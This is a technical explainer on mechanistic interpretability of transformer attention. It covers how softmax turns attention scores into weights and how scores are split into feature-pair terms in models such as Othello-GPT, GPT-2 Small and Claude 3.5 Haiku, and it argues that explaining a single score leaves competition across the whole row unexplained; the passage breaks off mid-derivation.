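# Explaining softmax attention patterns in transformers: the limits of decomposing one score at a time

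## How an attention head turns scores into weights

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its attention heads carry information between token positions. For each token, a head divides one unit of attention among that token and the tokens before it, then copies information from each in proportion to its share. The full table of shares for one head on one text is the head's attention pattern. Explaining an attention pattern means working out why the head divided its attention as it did, for example why it gave most of it to one particular word. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to break trained networks down into steps a person can follow.

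*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer architecture for machine translation. Language models still compute attention in nearly the same way.

### The attention score

A language model keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. The larger model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, vectors of 2,880 numbers, and 36 layers with 64 attention heads each.

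The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each later component, whether an attention head or a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a block that works on one position at a time), takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

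A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To score a pair of positions, it takes the dot product of the query at one with the key at the other. The token that attends sits at the query position, and a token it may attend to sits at a key position (some papers say destination and source). Write $x_q$ and $x_k$ for the residual stream at the two positions. The query is $W_Q x_q$, the key is $W_K x_k$, and the attention score is

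$$s = \frac{(W_Q x_q)\cdot(W_K x_k)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the original transformer and 64 again in gpt-oss.

The combined matrix $W_{QK}$ is called the QK matrix. It is impractical for running a model, since for one gpt-oss head it would have about 8.3 million entries, compared with about 370,000 in the two smaller matrices. It is useful for analysis because it shows that the score is a bilinear form, meaning that the score is linear in $x_q$ when $x_k$ is fixed and linear in $x_k$ when $x_q$ is fixed. So if $x_q$ and $x_k$ are each a sum of two parts, the score is exactly a sum of four terms, one for each pairing. The residual stream is already a sum, so anyone who can name its parts can split a score into named terms.

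The formula is slightly more complicated in real models. Most normalise the vector before it enters a head. Elhage and colleagues fold this step into the weight matrices, except for one scaling factor that varies by position. Many models, including gpt-oss, also use rotary position embeddings, which make the matrix between query and key depend on the two tokens' positions.

An attention head divides its scores by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of the query and the key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. At $d = 64$, an undivided score therefore has a standard deviation of 8. A gap of 8 between two scores gives one position nearly 3,000 times the weight of the other. Division reduces the gap to 1 and the factor to about 2.7. *From Approximation to Emergence*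 (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, says that without the division, attention is nearly one-hot early in training, with almost all the weight on a single position, and the gradients become badly scaled.

### Softmax and the weighted sum

For one query position, a head has a score at every key position. Those scores make up a row. In a model that generates text from left to right, a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and a causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity. Softmax then turns the row of scores into a row of attention weights. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for the row:

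$$a_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A masked position gets weight 0 because $e^{-\infty} = 0$. Every other position gets a positive weight, and the weights in each row sum to 1. The stacked rows form the attention pattern, which is zero above the diagonal.

A score depends on the residual stream at only two positions, but the softmax denominator sums over the whole row, so a weight depends on the residual stream at every position in that row. Elhage and colleagues describe the attention pattern as a function of the source and destination token, but add in an aside that it is technically a function of all the source tokens up to the destination. That may be a dozen tokens in a short prompt, or up to 131,072 in half of the attention layers in gpt-oss.

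In a few recent models, the weights don't sum to 1. Each head in gpt-oss has a learned bias in the denominator of its softmax, so its weights on the actual tokens sum to less than 1. OpenAI explains that this allows the head to attend to none of the tokens. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with this kind of bias.

What the head finally produces is a weighted sum of values. The value at each key position is $W_V x_k$. The head multiplies each value by its attention weight, adds them up, and applies an output matrix $W_O$:

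$$\text{output} = \sum_k a_k\, W_O W_V\, x_k$$

The head adds this vector to the residual stream at the query position. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what information it moves from there. These two parts are usually called the QK circuit and the OV circuit, as in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), and only the QK circuit contains a softmax.

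### A row of four positions

Suppose a query can attend to four key positions: the first token of the text and three later tokens, A, B and C. (C can be the query token itself, since the mask lets a token attend to itself.) Each score is the sum of three terms. T1 adds 2 at every position, T2 adds 1 only at A, and T3 subtracts 1 at B and 2 at C.

| Key position | T1 | T2 | T3 | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight |
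|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.237 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 20.086 | 0.644 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.087 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.032 |

The exponentials sum to 31.19, so A's weight is 20.086 divided by 31.19, or 0.644. About 64% of what the head copies comes from A, 24% from the first token, and 12% from B and C together.

Explaining why A gets 64% of the attention takes some thought, even though every term in the row is known. A's own score is 3, which comes from T1 and T2. But A's weight also depends on the other three scores, and T3 helped to set two of them, although it adds nothing to A's score. An explanation has to show how the three terms produce the weight of 0.644 and account for each term's role.

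### Features and circuits

In a real model the terms are unlabelled, and researchers want terms they can interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes first finding features, the interpretable building blocks of the model's computation, and then finding circuits, the processes by which features interact to produce an output. Single neurons make poor building blocks, since many respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

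Features usually come from sparse dictionary learning, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, set out in two equations. A small auxiliary network takes a vector $h$ from inside the model and computes a list of activations $z$, from which it rebuilds a target vector $\tilde{h}'$:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The function $f$ keeps the activations from going negative. The list $z$ is much longer than $h$, often 32 times as long or more, but training pushes nearly all of its entries to zero on any one token. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that represents it. The network is a sparse autoencoder if its target is $h$ itself, and a transcoder if it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. For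 example, Hanna and colleagues show a feature that appears to fire at the end of plural noun subjects, such as "keys" in a sentence about the keys on a cabinet.

The dictionary never rebuilds the vector perfectly, and what it misses enters the analysis as an error term that nobody can interpret. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object more basically that the simple functions in a dictionary differ in form from the network's own parameters and nonlinearities, which makes it hard to connect an explanation in terms of features to the parts of the network that do the computing. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, and found that the pieces in the attention layers typically span several heads. If that holds in larger models, a single head may be the wrong unit to explain, regardless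 of how the analysis handles softmax.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long focused on decomposing models fully into components, but over the past year has shifted substantially towards work that could help AI safety within about 18 months.

### Frozen attention patterns

Much of the work on feature circuits has set aside the question about A for a practical reason. The main product of circuit tracing is an attribution graph, which maps a model's computation on a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly the features active on that prompt, together with the input tokens and the likely outputs. An edge measures how much one node directly contributes to another. These contributions add up exactly only if the path from one feature to the next is linear, and softmax is not. So Ameisen and colleagues record the attention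 weights that the model computed on the prompt and treat them as constants. They also freeze the scaling factor in the normalisation step and replace the MLPs with transcoders. The input to each feature is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

Freezing attention patterns goes back to a thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues about small models without MLPs. If we run such a model once, save every attention pattern, and run it again with the saved patterns in place of fresh ones, the output scores for the next token become a linear function of the input tokens. Understanding a transformer therefore involves two questions, what the model does given its attention patterns and why it has those patterns. An attribution graph with frozen patterns addresses only the first.

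Later projects also freeze attention patterns and leave their causes unexplained. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this in Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that reads images as well as text. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], does the same and leaves breaking the attention weights down into feature-level causes to future work.

How much this matters depends on the prompt. One of the test prompts in *Circuit Tracing* asks for the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", and its graph is informative because it has three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter still to come. The graph is less informative for a prompt that mentions an Aunt Sally and then breaks off after a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to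 the output "Sally", so a reader learns only that the model wrote the name because it appeared earlier. Research on small models had already found a better explanation, which is that an induction head attends to "Sally" because the token before it, "Aunt", matches the current token. None of this is in the graph, because it all happens in the QK circuit.

The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but left out the important step, which is how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where frozen patterns left their graphs "essentially useless", and Hanna and colleagues give a similar warning about the circuits their software finds.

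In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out to supply the missing explanation of why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another token. They expanded the bilinear score into pairs of features. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) later built this expansion into an interactive tool that computes it on demand for any query and key. Their studies with the tool examined one query-key pair at a time, and they acknowledge that anything a head does through competition among keys "would be invisible to us".

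## Splitting one attention score into feature pairs

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used the bilinear form of the attention score to split it into contributions from pairs of features in a small model that plays Othello. Kamath and colleagues later applied the same idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku and called it QK attribution.

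### The expansion

The analyst picks one head, one query position and one key position. A dictionary then expresses the residual stream at each position as a sum of active features, a constant bias, and a reconstruction error:

$$x_q = \sum_i z_i v_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j z'_j v_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is its activation at the query position, and $z'_i$ is its activation at the key position. Substituting both sums into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

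$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\Big(\sum_{i,j} z_i z'_j\, v_i^\top W_{QK} v_j + \sum_i z_i\, v_i^\top W_{QK} b + \sum_j z'_j\, b^\top W_{QK} v_j + b^\top W_{QK} b\Big) + E$$

where $E$ collects every product that includes an error. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write out the same expansion without $E$.

Each feature-pair term in the double sum is the product of two activations, which depend on the text, and a coefficient $v_i^\top W_{QK} v_j/\sqrt d$, which depends only on the head's weights and the dictionary. Positive terms raise the score and negative terms lower it. The analyst sorts the terms by absolute size and reads the labels of the features in the top pairs.

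Position A in the previous section's row of four has a score of 3. Suppose T1 comes from the query-side bias and a key-side feature that has activation 5 at every position, with a coefficient of 0.4. This bias term is 5 × 0.4 = 2. Suppose T2 comes from a query-side feature with activation 4 and a key-side feature with activation 2.5, with a coefficient of 0.1. This feature-pair term is 4 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 1. The list for A then contains these two terms, which add up to 3.

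Real lists are far longer. In their Othello model, He and colleagues count about 1,000 active features in each residual stream, so a single score has about a million pairs. Many of these pairs mean nearly the same thing. When they split one feature's activation into contributions from earlier features, the top three accounted for only a small part of it, and most of the others had the same or similar meanings. One way to shorten a list is to add up all the terms that share a particular query-side or key-side feature, which gives that feature's marginal contribution.

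Large terms can also cancel. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, studied a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets. At a token just after an inner closing bracket, an opening-bracket feature contributed 314% of the studied feature's activation, and negative contributions brought the total back to 100%. Feature pairs in an attention score can cancel in the same way, so the top-ranked pair may be larger than the score itself.

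For a given set of features, the terms sum exactly to the one score being explained if the analyst keeps all of them. A different dictionary would produce different terms with the same total, and the labels depend on how someone interprets the texts that activate each feature. He et al. and Kamath et al. both acknowledge that the calculation excludes softmax.

### Choices that change the list

A dictionary can describe the residual stream itself or the separate outputs that components add to it. He et al. chose the outputs, training one dictionary on the token embeddings and one on the output of each attention layer and each MLP. They objected to a single residual-stream dictionary because the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. A separate residual-stream dictionary for each layer avoids this problem, but then a layer's input and output are described in different features,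 so one description can't be subtracted from the other. Dictionaries trained on outputs also identify which component wrote each feature.

Kamath and colleagues instead trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. They had also tried attention-output dictionaries alongside transcoders, and a transcoder-like replacement for whole attention layers, but in both cases reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. With residual-stream autoencoders, however, influence that passes through an MLP elsewhere in the graph is no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand. This doesn't affect the split of a single score, which needs only the features at the head's input.

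Layer normalisation requires a similar decision, because it divides the vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all the features. He et al. treat the standard deviation that the model computed on the prompt as a constant. This makes the step linear without changing the score. However, a term no longer equals the drop in the score from deleting one of its features, because the deletion would also change the standard deviation.

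Liu and Deng study features from the weights alone, with no prompt, so they have no measured standard deviation to hold fixed and instead normalise each feature separately. They compared the resulting feature rankings with unnormalised ones in 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B. The average rank correlation in each layer was between 0.90 and 0.99 for queries and between 0.88 and 0.98 for keys. The order of the features is therefore similar with and without this normalisation, but the comparison doesn't cover the normalisation that the model applies to a real text.

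Bias terms often explain much of an attention score. The product of the query-side bias and a key-side feature raises the score of any token with that feature, regardless of the current token. Ge and colleagues found a layer-1 head in GPT-2 Small that attends to opening and closing square brackets from any position. They traced this mainly to a bias term that interacts with the bracket features, and a list of only feature pairs would omit this term.

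How position enters the list depends on the architecture. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, compares three designs:

- In the original design, the model adds a position vector to each token's vector. The score then has four parts: content with content, query content with key position, query position with key content, and position with position. Position can therefore have its own lines on the list.
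- ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, subtracts a fixed penalty proportional to the distance between the tokens. This adds one line that involves no features.
- Rotary embeddings rotate the query relative to the key by an amount that depends on their distance. For tokens $\Delta$ positions apart, the coefficient of a feature pair becomes $(R^{\Delta} W_Q v_i)\cdot(W_K v_j)/\sqrt d$, where $R$ is the rotation for one step.

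Most current language models use rotary embeddings or a variant of them. With rotary embeddings, position affects the terms for feature pairs instead of having a separate term, so the same two features can have a large term at one distance and a small one at another. The terms still sum exactly to the score, but the feature labels alone no longer explain why a term is large.

The larger the error, the less of the list can be interpreted. An error on the query side multiplies every feature on the key side, so the list may show what the head responds to in the key without showing what in the query matches it. The analyst can still add up all the terms that involve an error and compare the total with the score. If the total is half the score, the labelled terms account for only the other half.

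A dictionary can reduce its error by using more features at once, but this makes the list of feature pairs longer. He and colleagues rebuilt the activations almost perfectly with only a light penalty for active features, which they suspect was too light. About 75% of the features in each dictionary were dead, meaning they almost never activated.

### Othello-GPT and GPT-2 Small

The Othello model in He and colleagues' study has 1.2 million parameters, six layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers. It reads the moves of a game and predicts a legal next move, without learning tactics. Each dictionary has 1,024 features. To label a feature, the researchers looked at the 2,048 positions, out of 1.2 million, that activated it most.

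Earlier research had found heads in such models that attend to the current player's own moves and other heads that attend to the opponent's. Head 0 in layer 1 (counting layers from 0) attends to the opponent's moves, and He and colleagues split its score from the 14th token to the 13th into feature pairs. The key-side features in the top pairs were the position embedding of token 13 and one feature each from the attention and MLP outputs of layer 0, all of which indicate that White made this move. The query-side features were the position embedding of token 14 and another feature from layer-0 attention, which indicate a move by Black. The score is high because the query and key features indicate opposite colours. Position embeddings can indicate colour because the players nearly always alternate.

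This is a clean result about a single score in a tiny model. He and colleagues describe attention to the opponent's moves as fairly general behaviour for this head, but they don't claim a general understanding of the model.

Ge and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, applied the method to GPT-2 Small and to ordinary English. In one of their sentences, "WebM" appears near the start and again at the end. At the second "Web", the model has to predict "M", and a layer-5 head attends to the first "M". The largest terms in that attention score come from pairing a "Web" feature on the query side with a key-side feature for tokens that come right after "Web". This is the same induction mechanism as in the Aunt Sally example, but here the features identify the matching word.

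They then asked how the "M" came to carry a feature about the word before it. The feature came mostly through a layer-2 head that attends to the previous token. That head's score traces back to layer-0 attention features that collect information from the position embeddings. An analyst can keep alternating between asking what a head copied and asking why it attended there. Each round adds more frozen attention weights, and the analyst has to decide which are worth splitting.

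### Interactions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A larger model has many heads, and an edge in an attribution graph may pass through several of them. Kamath and colleagues therefore needed a way to choose which scores to split. With ordinary transcoder graphs this is hard, since the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Placing dictionaries at every layer limits each edge to a single layer, where its attention part is a plain sum over heads. The head loading is one head's share of that sum. For a source feature $m$ at the key position and a target feature $n$ at the query position, it is

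$$\text{loading}_h = a_h\, z_m z_n\; v_n^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_m$$

where $a_h$ is the head's attention weight between the two positions. A loading is large if the head attends strongly and its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target. The analyst finds the heads with large loadings and then lists the feature pairs behind their scores.

For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the edges from "Sally" to the prediction pass through a small set of heads. The terms in their attention scores suggest that these heads attend to names in general, and more strongly to names of aunts and uncles. They can favor those names because the token "Sally" carries a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle, much as the "M" in GPT-2 Small carried a feature for following "Web".

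Other heads had put that information on "Sally" by attending from "Sally" to the first "Aunt". Their scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding name" features on the key side. The key-side features also respond to words such as "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues left position out of this analysis. If a text contained several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, and a match between these two features couldn't explain that preference by itself.

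A variant of the prompt mentions Aunt Mary Sue and ends with a second "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". The list of feature pairs contains two separate matches. "Mary" features in the query interact with "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, and "Name of Aunt/Uncle" features in the query interact with those in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "Name of Aunt/Uncle", are weak.

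The weak cross terms rule out a single shared match. The four terms form a table with query features as rows and key features as columns, and the two matches sit on the diagonal. If one underlying interaction produced all four, each entry would be a row factor times a column factor, and the product of the diagonal entries would equal the product of the other two. Two large entries on the diagonal and two small ones off it can't satisfy this, so the table has rank 2 and the full table of terms has rank at least 2. Kamath and colleagues add that even this picture is a great simplification. The other contributions include a query-side bias that favours name features in general.

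A query-side bias also affects attention in the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. In the heads that select the answer, this bias interacts with "correct answer" features on the key side, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers at all times. The "correct answer" features also interact with a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthens the tendency when such an answer is due. These interactions supply the step missing from the original attribution graph, but they leave open how the model worked out that 1945 was correct. The graph linked that judgment to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but it could not be traced further because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

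Haiku also has to judge statements, for example when a prompt asks for a yes or no on whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Fairly similar features on "banana" feed the answer whether the question says "yellow" or "red", but they pass through different heads. Kamath and colleagues call the heads that carry the information concordance heads when the colour is right and discordance heads when it is wrong. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

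The feature pairs explain the difference. In both sets of heads, colour features on the query side interact with banana features on the key side, but with opposite signs. Yellow with banana adds to the score of a concordance head and subtracts from the score of a discordance head, while red with banana does the reverse. The same heads also distinguish a correct sum from an incorrect one. For "18+5=23", the query side has a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5. This feature interacts with the feature for "5" in one version of the prompt and the feature for "6" in the other, again with opposite signs in the two kinds of head. Negative terms matter as much as positive ones here, which is a good reason to sort feature pairs by absolute size.

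Kamath and colleagues also study a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit". The relevant attention scores involve "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examines an English prompt about the opposite of "large" in a model with sparse attention. Five query-key pairs in late layers carry 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer "small". The paper describes its results as in agreement with those of Kamath and colleagues, but the match is loose. In the sparse model, the "opposite" features act through the keys, while the queries depend mainly on features linked to bracketed tokens.

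Kamath and colleagues also tested several of these readings by steering the features, a separate check from the arithmetic of the list. Most of the readings rest on one prompt or a few variants of it, and Kamath and colleagues expect a head to generally have other roles across a broader range of texts.

### HeadVis and other tools in 2026

HeadVis, a tool by Luger and colleagues, shows how attention heads behave across ordinary text as well as on chosen prompts. A user can find a head that is extreme on some measure, browse passages where it attends strongly, and see the feature pairs that contribute to any one attention score. The features come from a dictionary of 10 million, trained across the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

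In one poem, a head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head couldn't do this, because "gleam" hasn't occurred before. The leading feature pair combines a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Its flexibility is therefore in the QK circuit, and the list of feature pairs shows what it matches on.

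In another case the feature list was more useful than the tokens. A head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. The top pair is an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had written the Zambian feature at the "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head attends more strongly between things that don't belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, and across 51 other African countries the median was 0.27. They also tested 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. The head attended most from the country to the foreign city 98% of the time. They still think this is only part of what the head does.

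The coefficients in the expansion are properties of the head, not of a particular text, so they are useful even without the activations. Luger and colleagues used them to study the head that selects multiple-choice answers. The head's key weights bring the "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark content as relevant, although these features are almost at right angles in the residual stream. Selecting multiple-choice answers therefore looks like one instance of a broader behaviour.

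Liu and Deng used the coefficients to pick out query-side features whose possible attention, after a softmax over all key-side features, goes almost entirely to ten key-side features. They then compared deleting one of these features from the query position with deleting a comparable feature. In every layer they tested in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the selected feature changed the head's actual row of attention weights more in at least 93% of pairs. The coefficients therefore help predict which features matter to a row, but not which token will gain or lose attention.

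Public tools now offer similar lists. A circuit tracer for Qwen3-1.7B, described by Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, shows the top feature pairs and the top marginal contributions for the units of Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) had already tried feature pairs with Lorsa on an induction circuit in a two-layer model. Other researchers split the score without a sparse dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for readable low-rank parts of the space that queries and keys share, and some groups use the singular vectors of the QK matrix.

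A list of feature pairs for one score can still suggest the wrong general rule. Haiku splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, "1" and the last three digits, and one head in HeadVis attends from the digits back to the "1". On individual examples, the leading pair is a query feature for the particular digits and a key feature for "1", which is consistent with the head handling all thousand years. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown this cut-off.

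## Why one decomposed score does not explain an attention weight

In 2024, He and colleagues described this limit in the same paper that applied single-score decomposition to Othello. Because of softmax, a change to any one score affects attention across the whole sequence. They wrote that decomposing scores one at a time "fails to interpret their relative strength", and they thought a fuller account of attention patterns needed more work.

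Kamath and colleagues described the same limit in July 2025 as competition between positions. To explain why a head attended to one token, an analyst may need to understand why it didn't attend to the others. They could compute feature-pair terms, including negative ones, at every position, but they had no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that mattered and had to look for them by hand. They still found the lists for single scores useful.

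In the row of four positions from the first section, A's list contains T1 and T2 but misses T3, which lowers only the scores of B and C and so raises A's attention weight.

| Change to the row | Terms on A's list | A's weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | T1 +2, T2 +1 | 0.644 |
| Remove T1 from every position | T2 +1 | 0.644 |
| Remove T1 from A only | T2 +1 | 0.197 |
| Remove T2 | T1 +2 | 0.399 |
| Remove T3 | T1 +2, T2 +1 | 0.475 |
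| Add 3 to B's score | T1 +2, T2 +1 | 0.242 |

If A's list is "T1 +2, T2 +1", A's weight can be 0.644, 0.475 or 0.242. If the list contains only T2, the weight can be 0.644 or 0.197. So no formula can recover A's weight from A's list alone.

The order of the list is also misleading. T1 is the largest term, but removing it from the whole row does not change the attention weights. Removing T3, which isn't on the list, lowers A's weight by 0.169, about 70% of the effect of removing T2. T3 lowers the scores of B and C, which leaves more attention for A. Kamath and colleagues had to find this kind of inhibitory effect by hand.

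### Terms shared by the whole row

If every score in a row rises by the same constant $c$, the weights stay the same, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

$$\frac{e^{s_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{s_k}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{s_j}} = a_k$$

This property is called shift invariance, and *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, lists it among the basic properties of softmax. Differences between scores therefore fully determine the attention weights, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states in a theorem.

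T1 adds 2 to all four scores, so it can't explain why A gets more attention than the other positions. The same would be true if it added 200. T1 does raise A's score, and if A alone lost it, A's weight would fall to 0.197. But the other three positions get the same increase, so T1 explains only why A doesn't fall behind them.

Many transformers have a term like this because they add a learned bias vector to every key, which adds the dot product of the query and that bias to every score in the row. In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) proved that this bias has no effect on attention and tested the result in trained models. They replaced the key biases in RoBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned here to classify text, with random numbers between −5 and 5. Accuracy on a sentiment task stayed at 96.44%, but randomizing the query biases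 in the same way reduced it to 70.07%. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, random query biases reduced accuracy from 90.6% to 41.0%, while random key biases again changed nothing. Decomposing a score in the altered model might therefore reveal a large key-bias term that has no effect on where the head attends.

*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) repeats the result for any softmax attention head, but the result fails for heads that apply rotary embeddings after adding the bias. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) write out the score for such models in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Its key-bias term includes a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the term varies along the row and can raise the score more at some distances than at others.

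The expansion into features in the previous section also has shared terms. A product of a query-side feature with the key-side constant $b$ involves nothing specific to the key position, so without rotary embeddings it is the same along the whole row apart from differences in the normalisation factor. Such a product can rank near the top of every list in the row yet explain almost nothing about the pattern. A product of the query-side constant with a key-side feature, by contrast, raises the score only at positions that have the feature. The product that favours names in the Aunt Mary Sue prompt can help to explain why the heads attend to names more than to other words, but not why they attend to one name more than another.

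Shift invariance also means that the sign of a score has no meaning by itself. A row of scores of −5, −6 and −9 gives the same weights as a row of 5, 4 and 1. Liu and Deng added up the possible scores between features in each layer. The totals were strongly positive in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B but negative in almost every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Reading Llama's scores one at a time would wrongly suggest that its heads suppress attention to everything, so Liu and Deng applied softmax across each row before judging which features a query would attend to most.

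Models with a learned bias in the softmax denominator, such as gpt-oss, are an exception to shift invariance. The bias acts like an extra position with a fixed score. If the row of four had such a bias with a score of 2, A's weight would be 0.521, and removing T1 from all four token scores would reduce it to 0.234. A would still have 64.4% of the attention that goes to tokens, but the four tokens together would receive much less attention. In these models, a term shared by all the token scores therefore affects how much total attention the head gives to the text.

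### The effect of each score on a weight

The derivative of a weight with respect to each score in its row shows how much each one matters for small changes. The logarithm of A's weight is $s_A - \log\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Its derivative with respect to $s_j$ is $1-a_A$ if $j$ is A itself, and $-a_j$ if $j$ is any other position. Multiplying by $a_A$ gives the derivative of the weight:

$$\frac{\partial a_A}{\partial s_j} = a_A\,(\mathbf 1[j=A] - a_j)$$

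where $\mathbf 1[j=A]$ is 1 for A and 0 otherwise. This is zero only if a weight is exactly 0 or 1, which softmax never produces from finite scores. Every position that the query can attend to therefore affects A's weight.

| Score that changes | Derivative of A's weight |
|---|---|
| A | 0.229 |
| First token | −0.153 |
| B | −0.056 |
| C | −0.021 |

The four derivatives sum to zero apart from rounding, as shift invariance requires. So for small changes in the scores, the competing scores together have exactly as much influence on A's weight as A's own score does. This holds for a softmax row of any length. A list for A's score therefore covers only half of the total influence on A's weight.

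The competing half divides in proportion to attention weight, so the first token gets about two thirds of it here. In a long text, it may be spread over hundreds of positions that each matter little. If the row had 100 more positions with a score of 0, like C, A's weight would fall from 0.644 to 0.153, although none of them would have a weight above 0.01.

Derivatives are reliable only for small changes. If B's score increases by 3, the derivative of −0.056 predicts that A's weight will fall by about 0.17, to 0.476, but it falls to 0.242. The derivative at the starting point underestimates the drop because A's weight becomes more sensitive to B's score as B gains attention.

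In a feature pair, the key-side feature at A enters only A's score, but the query-side feature can enter every score in the row, since all of them use the same query. Suppose the query-side feature behind T2 also paired with features at B and C with negative coefficients, and that these pairs made up T3. Deleting either feature behind T2 would remove the same +1 term from A's list. Deleting the key-side feature at A would remove only T2 and reduce A's weight to 0.399, whereas deleting the query-side feature would also remove T3, leaving four equal scores and a weight of 0.25.

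The Ivory Coast example from HeadVis has this ambiguity. When "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast", the head's weight on the earlier "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, so the score of the "a" must have fallen by about 4.3 relative to the combined strength of the rest of the row. But the replacement changed the query, and potentially every score with it. The score of the "a" may have fallen, other scores may have risen, or both. A list of feature pairs for the "a" alone can't show which happened, even if its top pair names the right countries.

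### Terms that add in the score but not in the weight

Removing T2 lowers A's weight by 0.244, and removing T3 lowers it by 0.169. These add up to 0.413, but removing both terms lowers the weight by only 0.394, to 0.25. Each term's effect also depends on the order of removal. T2 lowers the weight by only 0.225 if it is removed after T3, and T3 lowers it by only 0.149 if it is removed after T2.

The reason is that the exponential turns sums into products. Written out by term, A's weight is

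$$a_A = \frac{e^{2}\,e^{1}}{e^{2} + e^{2}e^{1} + e^{2}e^{-1} + e^{2}e^{-2}}$$

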